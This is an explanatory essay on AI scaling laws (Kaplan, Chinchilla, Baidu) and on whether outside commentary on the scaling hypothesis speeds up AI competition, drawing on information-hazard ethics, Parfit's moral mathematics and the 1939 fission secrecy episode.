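# Does outside discussion of AI scaling do harm once the labs have published scaling laws themselves?

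## What the labs published and what is in dispute

Scaling means improving an AI model by making it larger and training it for longer, while leaving the method mostly unchanged. A language model is a program that learns to predict text. It has parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers measure its training text in tokens (words or pieces of words). Training also uses computing power, or compute. Between 2018 and 2022, OpenAI and Google-owned DeepMind published evidence that models improve predictably as parameters, tokens and compute increase.

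A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters, training data or compute. The *scaling hypothesis* is the much broader claim that continued scaling of existing methods will yield very general capabilities. The labs published scaling laws, but whether the hypothesis follows from them is a separate question. People who worry about fast AI progress disagree about whether outsiders do harm by discussing the hypothesis in public. The answer depends largely on exactly what the labs had already made public.

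### 2018: counting the compute

OpenAI's blog post *AI and compute*, published on 16 May 2018, estimates the total compute used to train a selection of well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a day, or about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Where a paper described its model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the length of the run and a guess at the share of the chips' capacity in use (usually a third). For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics cards for five or six days, the chip-based estimate is 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and the direct count is 0.0054. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is tolerable because the trend covers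 a factor of more than 300,000.

That growth works out to a doubling every 3.4 months, or roughly a factor of ten each year. Under Moore's Law, with a doubling every two years, compute would have grown sevenfold over the same period. The post originally gave 3.5 months. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, from AI Impacts, a research group outside the labs, preserves that wording and notes that the group had not verified the calculations. Later counts that included more systems put the doubling time for 2012 to 2021 closer to six months. Better chips explained only part of the growth. According to OpenAI, most of it came from researchers continuing to find ways to run more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

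OpenAI presented the post as a warning. It argued that capabilities might rise quickly, so work on safety and malicious use had to start at once, and policymakers needed foresight to get ahead of the trend. In an addendum that extended the data back to 1959, OpenAI also recommended that policymakers consider more funding for academic AI research, since some of that research was getting expensive. OpenAI wrote only briefly about whether more compute improved results, saying that within many domains "more compute seems to lead predictably to better performance".

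### 2020: the scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, quantified that remark in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Others had published similar curves earlier, including a group at Baidu in 2017. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and scored each model by its *loss*, an average penalty for bad predictions. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the penalty is $-\ln p$, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as $p$ shrinks.

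The loss turned out to follow a power law in each of the quantities they varied:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $C$ is the compute, assuming the developer uses it as efficiently as possible. Each formula holds only when the other quantities are not the bottleneck. The exponents are more interesting than the constants $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$, which depend on details such as how text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

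Under the third formula, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$, a drop of about 11%. A loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.67. Since $e^{3.0} \approx 20$ and $e^{2.67} \approx 14.5$, this is like going from guessing among 20 equally likely tokens to guessing among 14 or 15. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

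These returns diminish steeply but very regularly. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the top. The shape of the model hardly mattered, and Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. For anyone planning a budget, this regularity matters more than the size of the gains, because they can train cheap models and extrapolate to predict roughly how an expensive one would perform. Dario Amodei, a co-author and OpenAI research leader who later cofounded the rival lab Anthropic, described doing this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His group measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would continue for models costing $100 million and far beyond.

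Kaplan and colleagues also advised on how to divide a compute budget $C$ between model size and data. They found that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the data as only $C^{0.27}$. Ten times the compute would therefore call for a model about 5.4 times larger, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

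Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the scaling laws held, and so no good way of knowing when to trust them. They noted that the trends had to level off somewhere, because some of what people write is unpredictable in principle. Their own formulas contradicted one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by then. They also left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about.

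Four months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used its whole network for every token. Given a few worked examples in its prompt and no further training, GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic. Larger models were better at picking up a task from examples.

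### 2022: Chinchilla

In March 2022 DeepMind corrected the budgeting advice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how large a model should be, and how much text it should see, if the compute is fixed in advance. They relied on an approximation that Kaplan and colleagues had already used:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The factor of six comes from counting operations. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. By this count, training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

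With $C$ fixed, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. A model that is too large for its budget stops training before it has learned much, and a model that is too small can't make full use of the text. The loss is lowest at some size in between, and *compute-optimal* training means training a model of that size. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find it. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of various sizes on each, and plotted the losses to find the best size for each budget. All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as many of each.

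They also fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The 1.69 is an estimate of the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the last is the penalty for limited training data. These terms show what was wrong with Gopher, DeepMind's previous large model, and why Hoffmann and colleagues expected a smaller model, Chinchilla, to beat it. The penalties below come from putting each model's size and token count into their formula.

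| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute by the $6ND$ rule | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Penalty for model size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

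(Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two budgets as equal. The $6ND$ rule is only approximate, and it puts Chinchilla about a sixth higher.)

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text, so extra parameters could hardly have reduced it. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size adds 0.03 to the loss, while its additional training data removes 0.09. The net reduction of 0.06 looks small, but it accompanied a gain of 7.6 percentage points on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. That put Chinchilla above the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had expected the best model to score by June 2023. Chinchilla was also four times smaller than Gopher, so it was cheaper to run.

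Hoffmann and colleagues think one reason for the error in the earlier advice was that Kaplan and colleagues used the same training schedule for all their runs, which skewed the comparison towards larger models. Training usually takes large corrective steps at first and smaller ones later, and it works best when the steps stop shrinking at about the time the data runs out. Losses measured partway through a long run are therefore worse than a short run with its own schedule would have achieved. The models in the 2020 study were also mostly much smaller, many of them under 100 million parameters.

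The 2022 numbers also have weak points. DeepMind had only two comparable runs at full scale, and the trend showed hints of a curve that would make the optimal models smaller still. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, disputed the reported confidence intervals. "Optimal" here also refers to training alone. A company that expects many users has a reason to train a smaller model for longer. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model at 0.6 times the optimal size needs only about 20% more training compute to reach the same loss. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best read as a result from 2022 rather than a standing rule.

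### What a reader could take from this

Someone who followed all these publications could have learned that scale works, how to spend a compute budget, and that a serious lab was betting on scale. These three lessons are useful to different people, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

The simplest idea, and the one with the widest audience, is that scale works. The 2020 paper established this in the narrow sense, that loss falls smoothly as compute rises, about as well as curve-fitting can. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which error falls as a power law, from a strong version, in which new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. They argue that only the weak version can be tested, because the strong version makes no exact prediction about which abilities will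 appear or when. The formulas above don't supply those predictions, and neither did GPT-3, though its example made the strong version more plausible.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, an outsider to the labs, went beyond the published curves to a claim about general intelligence. It presented OpenAI's graphs alongside a long list of results from other labs, all already public, and described a theory on which intelligence is just simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. The essay also noted that training GPT-3 had used only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, and that the cost was small by the standards of governments and large companies.

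Knowing how to allocate a compute budget is useful to people who have already decided to train a large model. Someone who was right about scale could still waste a great deal of money. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that most of the large models that followed GPT-3 were trained on the same number of tokens, about 300 billion, even as model size grew, to 530 billion parameters in one case. They estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on around 4 trillion. An essayist had little to contribute on this point, because finding the error took several hundred training runs. Another lab ran them and published the correction.

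That a serious lab was betting on scale isn't a finding in any of these papers. A reader has to infer it from the expense. When OpenAI wrote its 2018 post it believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, and two years later it had trained GPT-3 itself. In Amodei's account OpenAI's leadership was generally on board with the scaling hypothesis, while many people inside and outside the company were not. He has an obvious interest in being remembered as early and right, though the money OpenAI spent points the same way. For an executive who can't judge a log-log plot, the sight of a well-informed rival spending heavily may count for more than the plot does. (How other companies in fact reacted to GPT-3 is a question for later.)

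### The terms of the dispute

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), gave the name "information hazard" to a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information doesn't have to be secret. *Types of information hazards*, a forum post that reproduces Bostrom's definitions, includes the "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is already known. Outside discussion of scaling can therefore still be an information hazard after the labs have published, and the question is how much it adds to the risk.

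The *marginal harm* of a statement is the extra harm it causes compared with what would have happened had nobody made it. Suppose an essay leads a company to begin training large models in March, and without the essay it would have begun in September. The essay answers for six months at one company. It doesn't answer for everything the company goes on to build, and if the company would have begun in March anyway, it answers for nothing. (Whether six months' acceleration is harmful at all is a further question, but the people in this dispute mostly agree that it is.)

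A statement can have such an effect in two ways. Its *informing effect* comes from telling people something they did not know, as when an engineer learns from a blog post that parameters and tokens should grow together. Its *persuading effect* comes from making people believe, or act on, something they could already have read. For example, a finance director might dismiss the scaling curves when her own engineers show them to her, then approve the budget a year later after reading about them in a magazine. She learned nothing new from the article, but it changed what the company did. The two effects are hard to distinguish when someone could have read a paper but never did, which must be very common.

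The dispute concerns outside commentators, meaning writers, analysts and research groups who discuss scaling but don't work at one of the labs that build the most capable models. Some people think these commentators add almost no harm. They argue that the labs have already published the formulas and demonstrated the results, that anyone able to spend millions on a training run employs people who read such papers, and that the labs' own products persuade far better than any essay. Others reply that outsiders can do harm by persuading as well as by informing. Some companies and governments could fund large models but haven't yet committed to it, and doubt may be holding them back more than ignorance. An outsider who collects the scattered results, explains what they jointly imply and makes the conclusion respectable could bring them into the competition sooner, without revealing any new facts.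 A third group accepts that open discussion may speed things up somewhat but thinks the benefits outweigh this, because governments, safety researchers and the public can't prepare for something that nobody will discuss in front of them.

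## The case that outside discussion adds little

Those who think outsiders add almost nothing assume that the scaling laws are public, that the people able to act on them read the labs' papers, and that the labs have far more authority and reach than any commentator. If all three are true, an outsider who keeps quiet delays nobody, because every company that might have read an outsider's essay has seen the same finding elsewhere or soon will.

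These premises aren't equally secure. The scaling laws are public, but no paper established the scaling hypothesis, so an outsider who argues for it goes beyond what the labs have shown. Engineers at rival companies clearly read OpenAI's work, since so many of them settled on GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. That is weaker evidence about the people who approve budgets, who may never open a technical paper. A lab's product launch will reach more people than almost any blog post, though perhaps not more than an article in The Economist.

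Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, collected summaries of writing on information hazards. One piece recommends considering a fact's *counterfactual rarity*, meaning how many people already know it or will soon learn it regardless. If many do, the piece advises controlling the information's use instead of its spread, as governments do when they outlaw building nuclear weapons. Another piece concludes that discussing something already public is not an information hazard. Florian Dorner, who commented on the summaries, objected that information can be more or less public, and that a blanket rule would make it too easy to excuse a disclosure.

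The collection also includes a cautionary example, the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been possible but began happening all at once when the idea got publicity. This is weaker evidence against outside discussion of scaling, because a would-be poisoner may have no talent for inventing methods and no habit of reading about them, whereas a company that can afford a large training run pays people to follow the field.

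### Putting numbers on it

The argument is easier to examine as a calculation. The expected acceleration from a piece of commentary is roughly

$$A = n \times s \times d \times m$$

Here $n$ is the number of slower competitors, and $s$ is the chance that this commentary, rather than some other source, reaches the decision-maker. $d$ is the chance that it then changes the decision, and $m$ is how many months earlier the competitor starts as a result. The answer is in competitor-months. One competitor-month is one company starting a month early, or two companies each starting half a month early.

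Take five competitors, a 10% chance of changing the decision and six months gained. (These figures are only illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.) Before the labs publish, suppose the commentary has a 30% chance of being the source that gets through:

$$5 \times 0.30 \times 0.10 \times 6 = 0.9$$

Now suppose that publication cuts that chance to 2%:

$$5 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 \times 6 = 0.06$$

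The same essay used to speed up one competitor by about 27 days, and now speeds it up by less than two. Only $s$ has changed, so the case for outside discussion depends on how much publication actually lowers $s$.

Publication probably affects the other factors too. It may raise $d$, because an essay on scaling would have seemed eccentric in 2017 but could cite a working example after GPT-3. If $d$ rises to 30% while $s$ falls to 2%, the result is 0.18 competitor-months. Publication may also lower $m$. If the next product launch would have convinced the company a month later anyway, the essay speeds it up by one month instead of six, and with $d$ at its earlier value the result drops to 0.01. Errors in the guesses also multiply. If the true values of $s$, $d$ and $m$ are each three times higher than in the second calculation, the result is 1.6 competitor-months, more than in the first.

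A figure of 2% for $s$ is easy to believe as the chance of being first with the news, but harder to believe as the chance of persuading a director who has already heard it several times. The formula works well for the informing effect, which mostly disappears once the labs publish, and less well for the persuading effect. It also doesn't assign a value to a competitor-month. Most people in this dispute consider one harmful, though the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, calls the acceleration of one kind of system "neutral (or maybe positive)".

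### Epoch's answer in 2022

Jaime Sevilla defended outside discussion along these lines in June 2022, when he and six colleagues launched Epoch, a research organisation that measures trends in AI and forecasts its development. Their launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022), mentioned their study of the computing power used to train more than 100 models. The Economist, Our World in Data and the OECD had featured the study.

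This worried a commenter called ofer, who asked how Epoch decided what to analyse and how to communicate it. Forecasts of AI could be extremely beneficial, ofer wrote, but getting many people "more hyped about scaling up ML models" could be counterproductive, and The Economist had presented Epoch's work under the title "The blessings of scale". (Ofer did not claim that the article itself had done net harm.)

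Sevilla answered that talk of scaling was "unlikely to goad major companies to invest much more in AI", because "there are already huge incentives". He thought people in AI safety had become too reluctant to discuss such things. He added that this didn't excuse Epoch from thinking about how its work could do harm.

His claim is narrower than the general argument, because it is only about whether major companies would invest *much* more. He left out governments and companies on the edge of the field, which make up a large part of the slower competitors.

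Epoch was also more cautious in practice than the remark might suggest. Under the policy Sevilla described, any staff member could object when colleagues announced plans to publish something. The staff would then discuss it and hold the work back if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits. If they couldn't agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. They shared some unpublished work privately, case by case.

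Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often this had changed anything. Sevilla recalled three in-depth conversations about particular products, none of which had led to a substantive change. But he could also think of at least three occasions when Epoch had dropped a project, or edited something out of an article, on grounds such as "we may not want to call attention about this topic". (He downvoted part of this exchange, explaining that an organisation with secret projects might have to lie if someone asked about them. He later decided that he was overthinking it and retracted the votes.)

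Those decisions don't fit well with the idea that commentary on a public subject is harmless because everyone who matters has already read about it. Sevilla didn't name the topics, and some may not have been public at all. But Epoch's staff evidently believed that an outsider's attention could do harm in some cases, even if they thought scaling in general wasn't one of them.

### "The secret is out"

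*Just Pivot to AI*, a 2023 forum post subtitled "The secret is out", reaches a similar conclusion about the present but takes a much darker view of the past. Its author had until recently told people not to work on AI at all. The author thought that while the scaling hypothesis remained a secret, anything that risked convincing more people of it was "extremely risky, and imo very unethical". By the time of the post, the author believed that an arms race had begun and that those already in it would soon convince many of the remaining important doubters, including governments. The author therefore considered it acceptable to work on AI projects, though probably still not at the top labs.

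The author is using "secret" in an unusual sense, which comes from the investor Peter Thiel and means roughly an important truth that few people believe. The post concedes that the "proof" of the scaling hypothesis had been public for some time. What changed matters was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. According to the author, it took ChatGPT to convince Meta's AI researchers that scaling up existing methods was a plausible path beyond human intelligence. (The author gives no source for this, and what moved executives is a question for later.)

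On this account, the turning point came nearly three years after the scaling-law paper and eight months after Chinchilla. Anyone who accepts that date can't use the labs' publications to excuse what outsiders wrote in 2020 or 2021. Gwern Branwen's essay falls well inside the period when the 2023 post's author thought it wrong to persuade people. So does the launch of Epoch, five months before ChatGPT, though Sevilla considered the incentives already huge by then. Sevilla thought commentary was redundant once companies had strong reasons to invest, while the post's author wanted to see that companies believed they had those reasons.

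The author also grants, in defence of the commentary, that from the inside it might have seemed that the secret was obvious or that OpenAI was going to convince everyone anyway. But until recently there was hope that OpenAI would stop. While that hope lasted, $s$ was not close to zero, because the other source that would have made the commentary redundant might never have appeared.

### Were the incentives already huge?

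Later spending offers a partial test of Sevilla's remark. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together put about $410 billion into capital projects in 2025. After the first-quarter results of 2026, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in plans for the year, a rise of 77%, as Tom's Hardware reported. (Not all of this is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, for instance.)

Sevilla's view looks right about the present. Four of the companies best able to fund large models are spending on a scale that no essay could have brought about. Few large firms remain to be convinced, and the smaller group that outside discussion could still persuade is mostly governments.

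For 2022, the same figures suggest the opposite. Companies that later planned to add $315 billion to their spending in a single year were spending far below their limit when Sevilla wrote. Their incentives may have been huge, but they had not yet acted on most of them, so someone could still have persuaded them to spend more. This doesn't show that outside commentators did. By 2026 the companies had also seen ChatGPT and watched customers pay for products like it, so their incentives had grown. Sevilla could have given a poor reason and still been right that talk made little difference.

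The formula also leaves out how much each firm spends, because it counts only when a competitor starts. Commentary could still affect spending once every large firm has started. If a run of enthusiastic articles raised the four firms' spending plans for 2026 by 0.01%, the increase would be $72.5 million. No one knows whether articles have even that much influence, and sceptical articles presumably push spending down.

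### If everyone reasons this way

The argument has a logical problem, which is that too many people can use it. Any commentator can say that others have already done the damage, and a lab can say something very similar. Before GPT-3 appeared, Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion, so a defender of OpenAI could argue that the field would have scaled up without OpenAI. If fifty writers each add 0.06 competitor-months, each can truthfully call her own part tiny, but together they add three competitor-months.

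The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) discusses this kind of reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. One of the mistakes is to ignore effects because they are very small. Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that very slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, yet the victims end up in agony. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, restates the point as one about acts with "allegedly imperceptible effects" that together cause perceptible harm. By the same reasoning, a writer whose essay on scaling adds 0.06 competitor-months shouldn't round that down to zero. Her essay may do enough good to justify the harm, but that is a different defence from saying the harm is too small to count.

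Overdetermined effects are harder to handle. Suppose that two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither of them made a difference, since he would have died anyway. In 1984 Parfit held that we must also look at what the two do together. An act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because of the set it belongs to, a claim that *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines. Two essays could be related in the same way. Say that a company will invest six months earlier if it reads either one:

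| | Essay B appears | Essay B does not appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essay A appears | Six months earlier | Six months earlier |
| Essay A does not appear | Six months earlier | No change |

If both essays appear, each writer can correctly say that withdrawing hers would have changed nothing, even though the company would have waited if neither had published.

Parfit (1988) later decided that he had been mistaken about such cases. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, he wrote that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we together do. He argued that when I decide how to act, what other people do is "part of the circumstances", and I should do whatever has the best expected results given what I have reason to believe about them. Someone deciding whether to publish essay A should therefore ask how likely essay B is. If she puts it at 50%, her essay has an even chance of making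 the difference, and the expected acceleration is three months. If essay B is already out and the company has read it, the expected acceleration is zero.

The formula makes the same calculation, with $s$ standing for the chance that no other source does the job. So on Parfit's later view there is nothing wrong with the method, provided that people estimate $s$ honestly. (Some philosophers would want to know more than the expected results. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that intentions separate wrong acts from permissible ones in these cases. A writer who hoped to attract investment would then be worse placed than one who hoped to alert a regulator, even if both essays were equally redundant.)

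Estimating $s$ may be difficult. Parfit describes cases with two thresholds, in which nothing happens until enough people have contributed, and contributions beyond a certain number add nothing. An example would be a director who acts only after hearing the same thing from twenty people. Nobody who speaks to her can tell whether they are the third, the twentieth or the fortieth, so each can only estimate the chance that speaking will make a difference.

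A lab in OpenAI's position had a weaker excuse than a later commentator. In January 2020 it could point to Baidu's curves from 2017, but for most of what it was about to publish it could only predict that somebody else would soon find the same results. A lab that wants to publish can easily believe that prediction. If several labs believe it about one another, they will all publish, and all of them will seem to have been right. A related excuse is that someone less careful would otherwise say the same thing. Nonlinear lists this too, along with the reply that delaying a disclosure is usually better than making it first, unless one knows that someone else is about to make it.

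### Szilard and Joliot, 1939

Nuclear physicists had a version of this argument in the spring of 1939. They had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, the result could be a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep any such results among themselves. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, saying he would cable if his colleagues agreed on a plan. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used private papers and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

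Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot's group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons. A team at Columbia University that included Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, but at Szilard's urging it asked the journal to hold them. Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to ask whether Joliot would also delay publishing. Leading British physicists promised their support, and so did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had been doing related work.

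Joliot's group replied in early April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. It had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press about the Carnegie group's work on 24 February. Szilard cabled back that this work concerned *delayed* neutrons, which trickle out of the fragments after a nucleus has split. They were harmless, because there are too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot answered that same day that he was in favour of publishing. On 22 April Nature printed his group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

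So there had been a leak, but it revealed much less than the French supposed. Science Service had added to the confusion on 16 March with a release that wrongly described the French result as a confirmation of the Carnegie one. Weart thinks Joliot's group very likely saw this release. He also gives other reasons for the refusal. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group feared that competitors would publish first, making it harder for the group to raise money, and doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers from the Germans and the Soviets. As far as the French knew, the scheme also came only from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.

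Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account, gives a slightly different explanation, which is that Joliot apparently refused because of a letter in the *Physical Review* that was submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), Weart paraphrased the French attitude as "Everybody is going to know it pretty soon anyway."

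The April paper still had large effects. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and start experiments with uranium. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. It had these effects even though newspapers were already writing about atomic power and weapons, because it contained a number that nobody else had published and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility.

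Secrecy was also still useful after the first attempt to impose it had failed. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

Joliot is a better parallel for OpenAI than for an essayist, since his group had made the measurement itself. The outside commentators were reporters at Science Service, who had no results of their own and got an important point wrong. Joliot's group still cited their reporting when it turned Szilard down. The citation may have been only a pretext, but if the reporting did influence the decision, the reporters helped end the secrecy by giving the impression that it was already over.

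### What a late contribution adds

Someone who defends outside discussion can accept all this and still point out that order matters. Joliot's paper came early. A writer who discusses scaling in 2026 comes after the papers, ChatGPT and several hundred billion dollars of spending, and a last contribution can be harmless even where the sum of them is not. Suppose that each source has an independent 10% chance of convincing a certain company. The first source then has a 10% chance of making the difference. The twenty-first makes the difference only if the previous twenty fail and it succeeds:

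$$0.9^{20} \times 0.1 \approx 0.012$$

All 21 together have an 89% chance of convincing the company. The last adds about one percentage point, so it would be odd to blame its author for the other 88.

However, this is the chance before anyone knows whether the first twenty sources convinced the company. A slower competitor is by definition one that hasn't committed yet. If the twenty-first writer knows that the company has seen the other twenty and still hasn't committed, her chance of convincing it is back to 10%, as long as the sources are independent. They probably aren't, because a company that twenty arguments failed to convince is likely to be one that arguments don't persuade. That would make the true figure lower, perhaps much lower, unless her essay offers something the others lacked.

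A new essay may still matter to a company that past publications failed to convince, unless they left it with nothing new to learn. But the essay is redundant if a later event, such as the release of a rival's next product, would convince the company just as soon. Many such products have appeared since ChatGPT, so the argument that outside discussion adds little is much stronger for commentary written now than in 2020.

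## The case that synthesis and endorsement still speed adoption

After a scaling result is published, somebody at a company still has to notice it, understand it and believe it before it affects the budget. People who think outside commentators do harm argue that outsiders can help with these steps.

### Between the paper and the budget

Outsiders can speed adoption by picking out the important papers from the thousands published, combining separate results into one conclusion, explaining that conclusion to executives and officials, and vouching for it as people with nothing to sell.

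Selection matters because researchers read mostly within their own specialty, and few companies pay anyone to ask which of this year's papers should change their strategy. A newsletter that picks out one paper saves them the search. This can change a company's decision only if nobody there has already noticed the paper, somebody there trusts the newsletter, and the paper is strong enough to act on. A single paper often isn't.

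Joining results can produce a conclusion that none of the sources contains. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold each year. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that ten times the compute lowers a language model's loss by about 11%. Neither publication forecast the loss of the models of 2023, but a reader of both could make a crude forecast. If a model has a loss of 3.0 and the trend continues for three years, its successor will have a loss of about

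$$3.0 \times 0.89^3 \approx 2.1$$

This sum is crude, because OpenAI's trend covered all kinds of record-setting systems and later counts found slower growth. Any engineer at a rival company could do it in a minute. So combining results changes a decision only if the people who have them haven't already combined them, or have never told whoever controls the money what they concluded. The conclusion also has to call for some action that the separate results didn't.

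Executives and officials want to know what ten times the money would buy and how sure they can be of getting it, and rarely care about the exponent. A technology company's own engineers can usually tell them, so outside explanation adds most where there are no such engineers or nobody listens to them, which is truer of many governments than of Google. Explanation also helps only if confusion was holding the decision-maker back. A minister who understands scaling but would rather spend the money on hospitals won't change her mind because an article explains it again.

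Finally, a lab that is raising money to train a large model has a reason to claim that scale works. An outsider who gains nothing from the claim may be easier to believe, especially one whose work has appeared in The Economist, as Epoch's had by 2022. Such an endorsement can change a decision if the decision-maker distrusts the labs' motives, thinks the outsider is competent and disinterested, and has no equally trusted adviser. It may matter less if she can also see a rival lab spending its own money on scale.

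An outsider only has to supply whatever is missing at a particular company. If the researchers understand the scaling curves but the board suspects hype, an endorsement might help, but a clear summary would not. The effect of an essay is hard to predict, even for its author, because she doesn't know what her readers are missing.

### Baidu's 2017 paper

The best example of a published result that few people acted on came two years before OpenAI's scaling laws. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and seven colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured how a model's error falls as its training data grows. They trained strong existing models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on small fractions of the usual data, roughly doubling the amount each time. For each amount, they searched for the model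 size that worked best. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time across many graphics chips.

In every domain the error followed a power law over a wide range:

$$\varepsilon(m) \approx \alpha\, m^{\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the amount of training data, and $\beta$ is a negative exponent that determines how quickly error falls as data grows. Better model designs lowered $\alpha$ but left $\beta$ almost unchanged. The exponents differed a great deal between domains. Halving the error takes $2^{1/|\beta|}$ times as much data, as shown in the last column below.

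| Task | Exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

(The rows are only roughly comparable, because the two language-modelling tasks use a loss and the others count mistakes.)

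Someone who read these figures as investment advice would have put money into collecting photographs and speech recordings. The figures make language modelling, which later became the main business of OpenAI and its rivals, look like the worst investment. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data to improve significantly. They stressed that computing power had to keep growing and told chip designers that faster hardware would bring predictable gains in accuracy, but they did not suggest that a model trained to predict text might learn to do anything else.

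In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Gwern*, Gwern Branwen said that this should have been the most important paper of the year, but that people overlooked it for two reasons. It had no immediate implication, so they forgot it while they discussed DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, or the Transformer, the network design on which GPT-3 is based. They also believed that progress came from clever algorithms rather than from compute. He partly blames the research literature for this belief, because researchers tell a tidy story of insight and leave out the trial and error that compute made possible.

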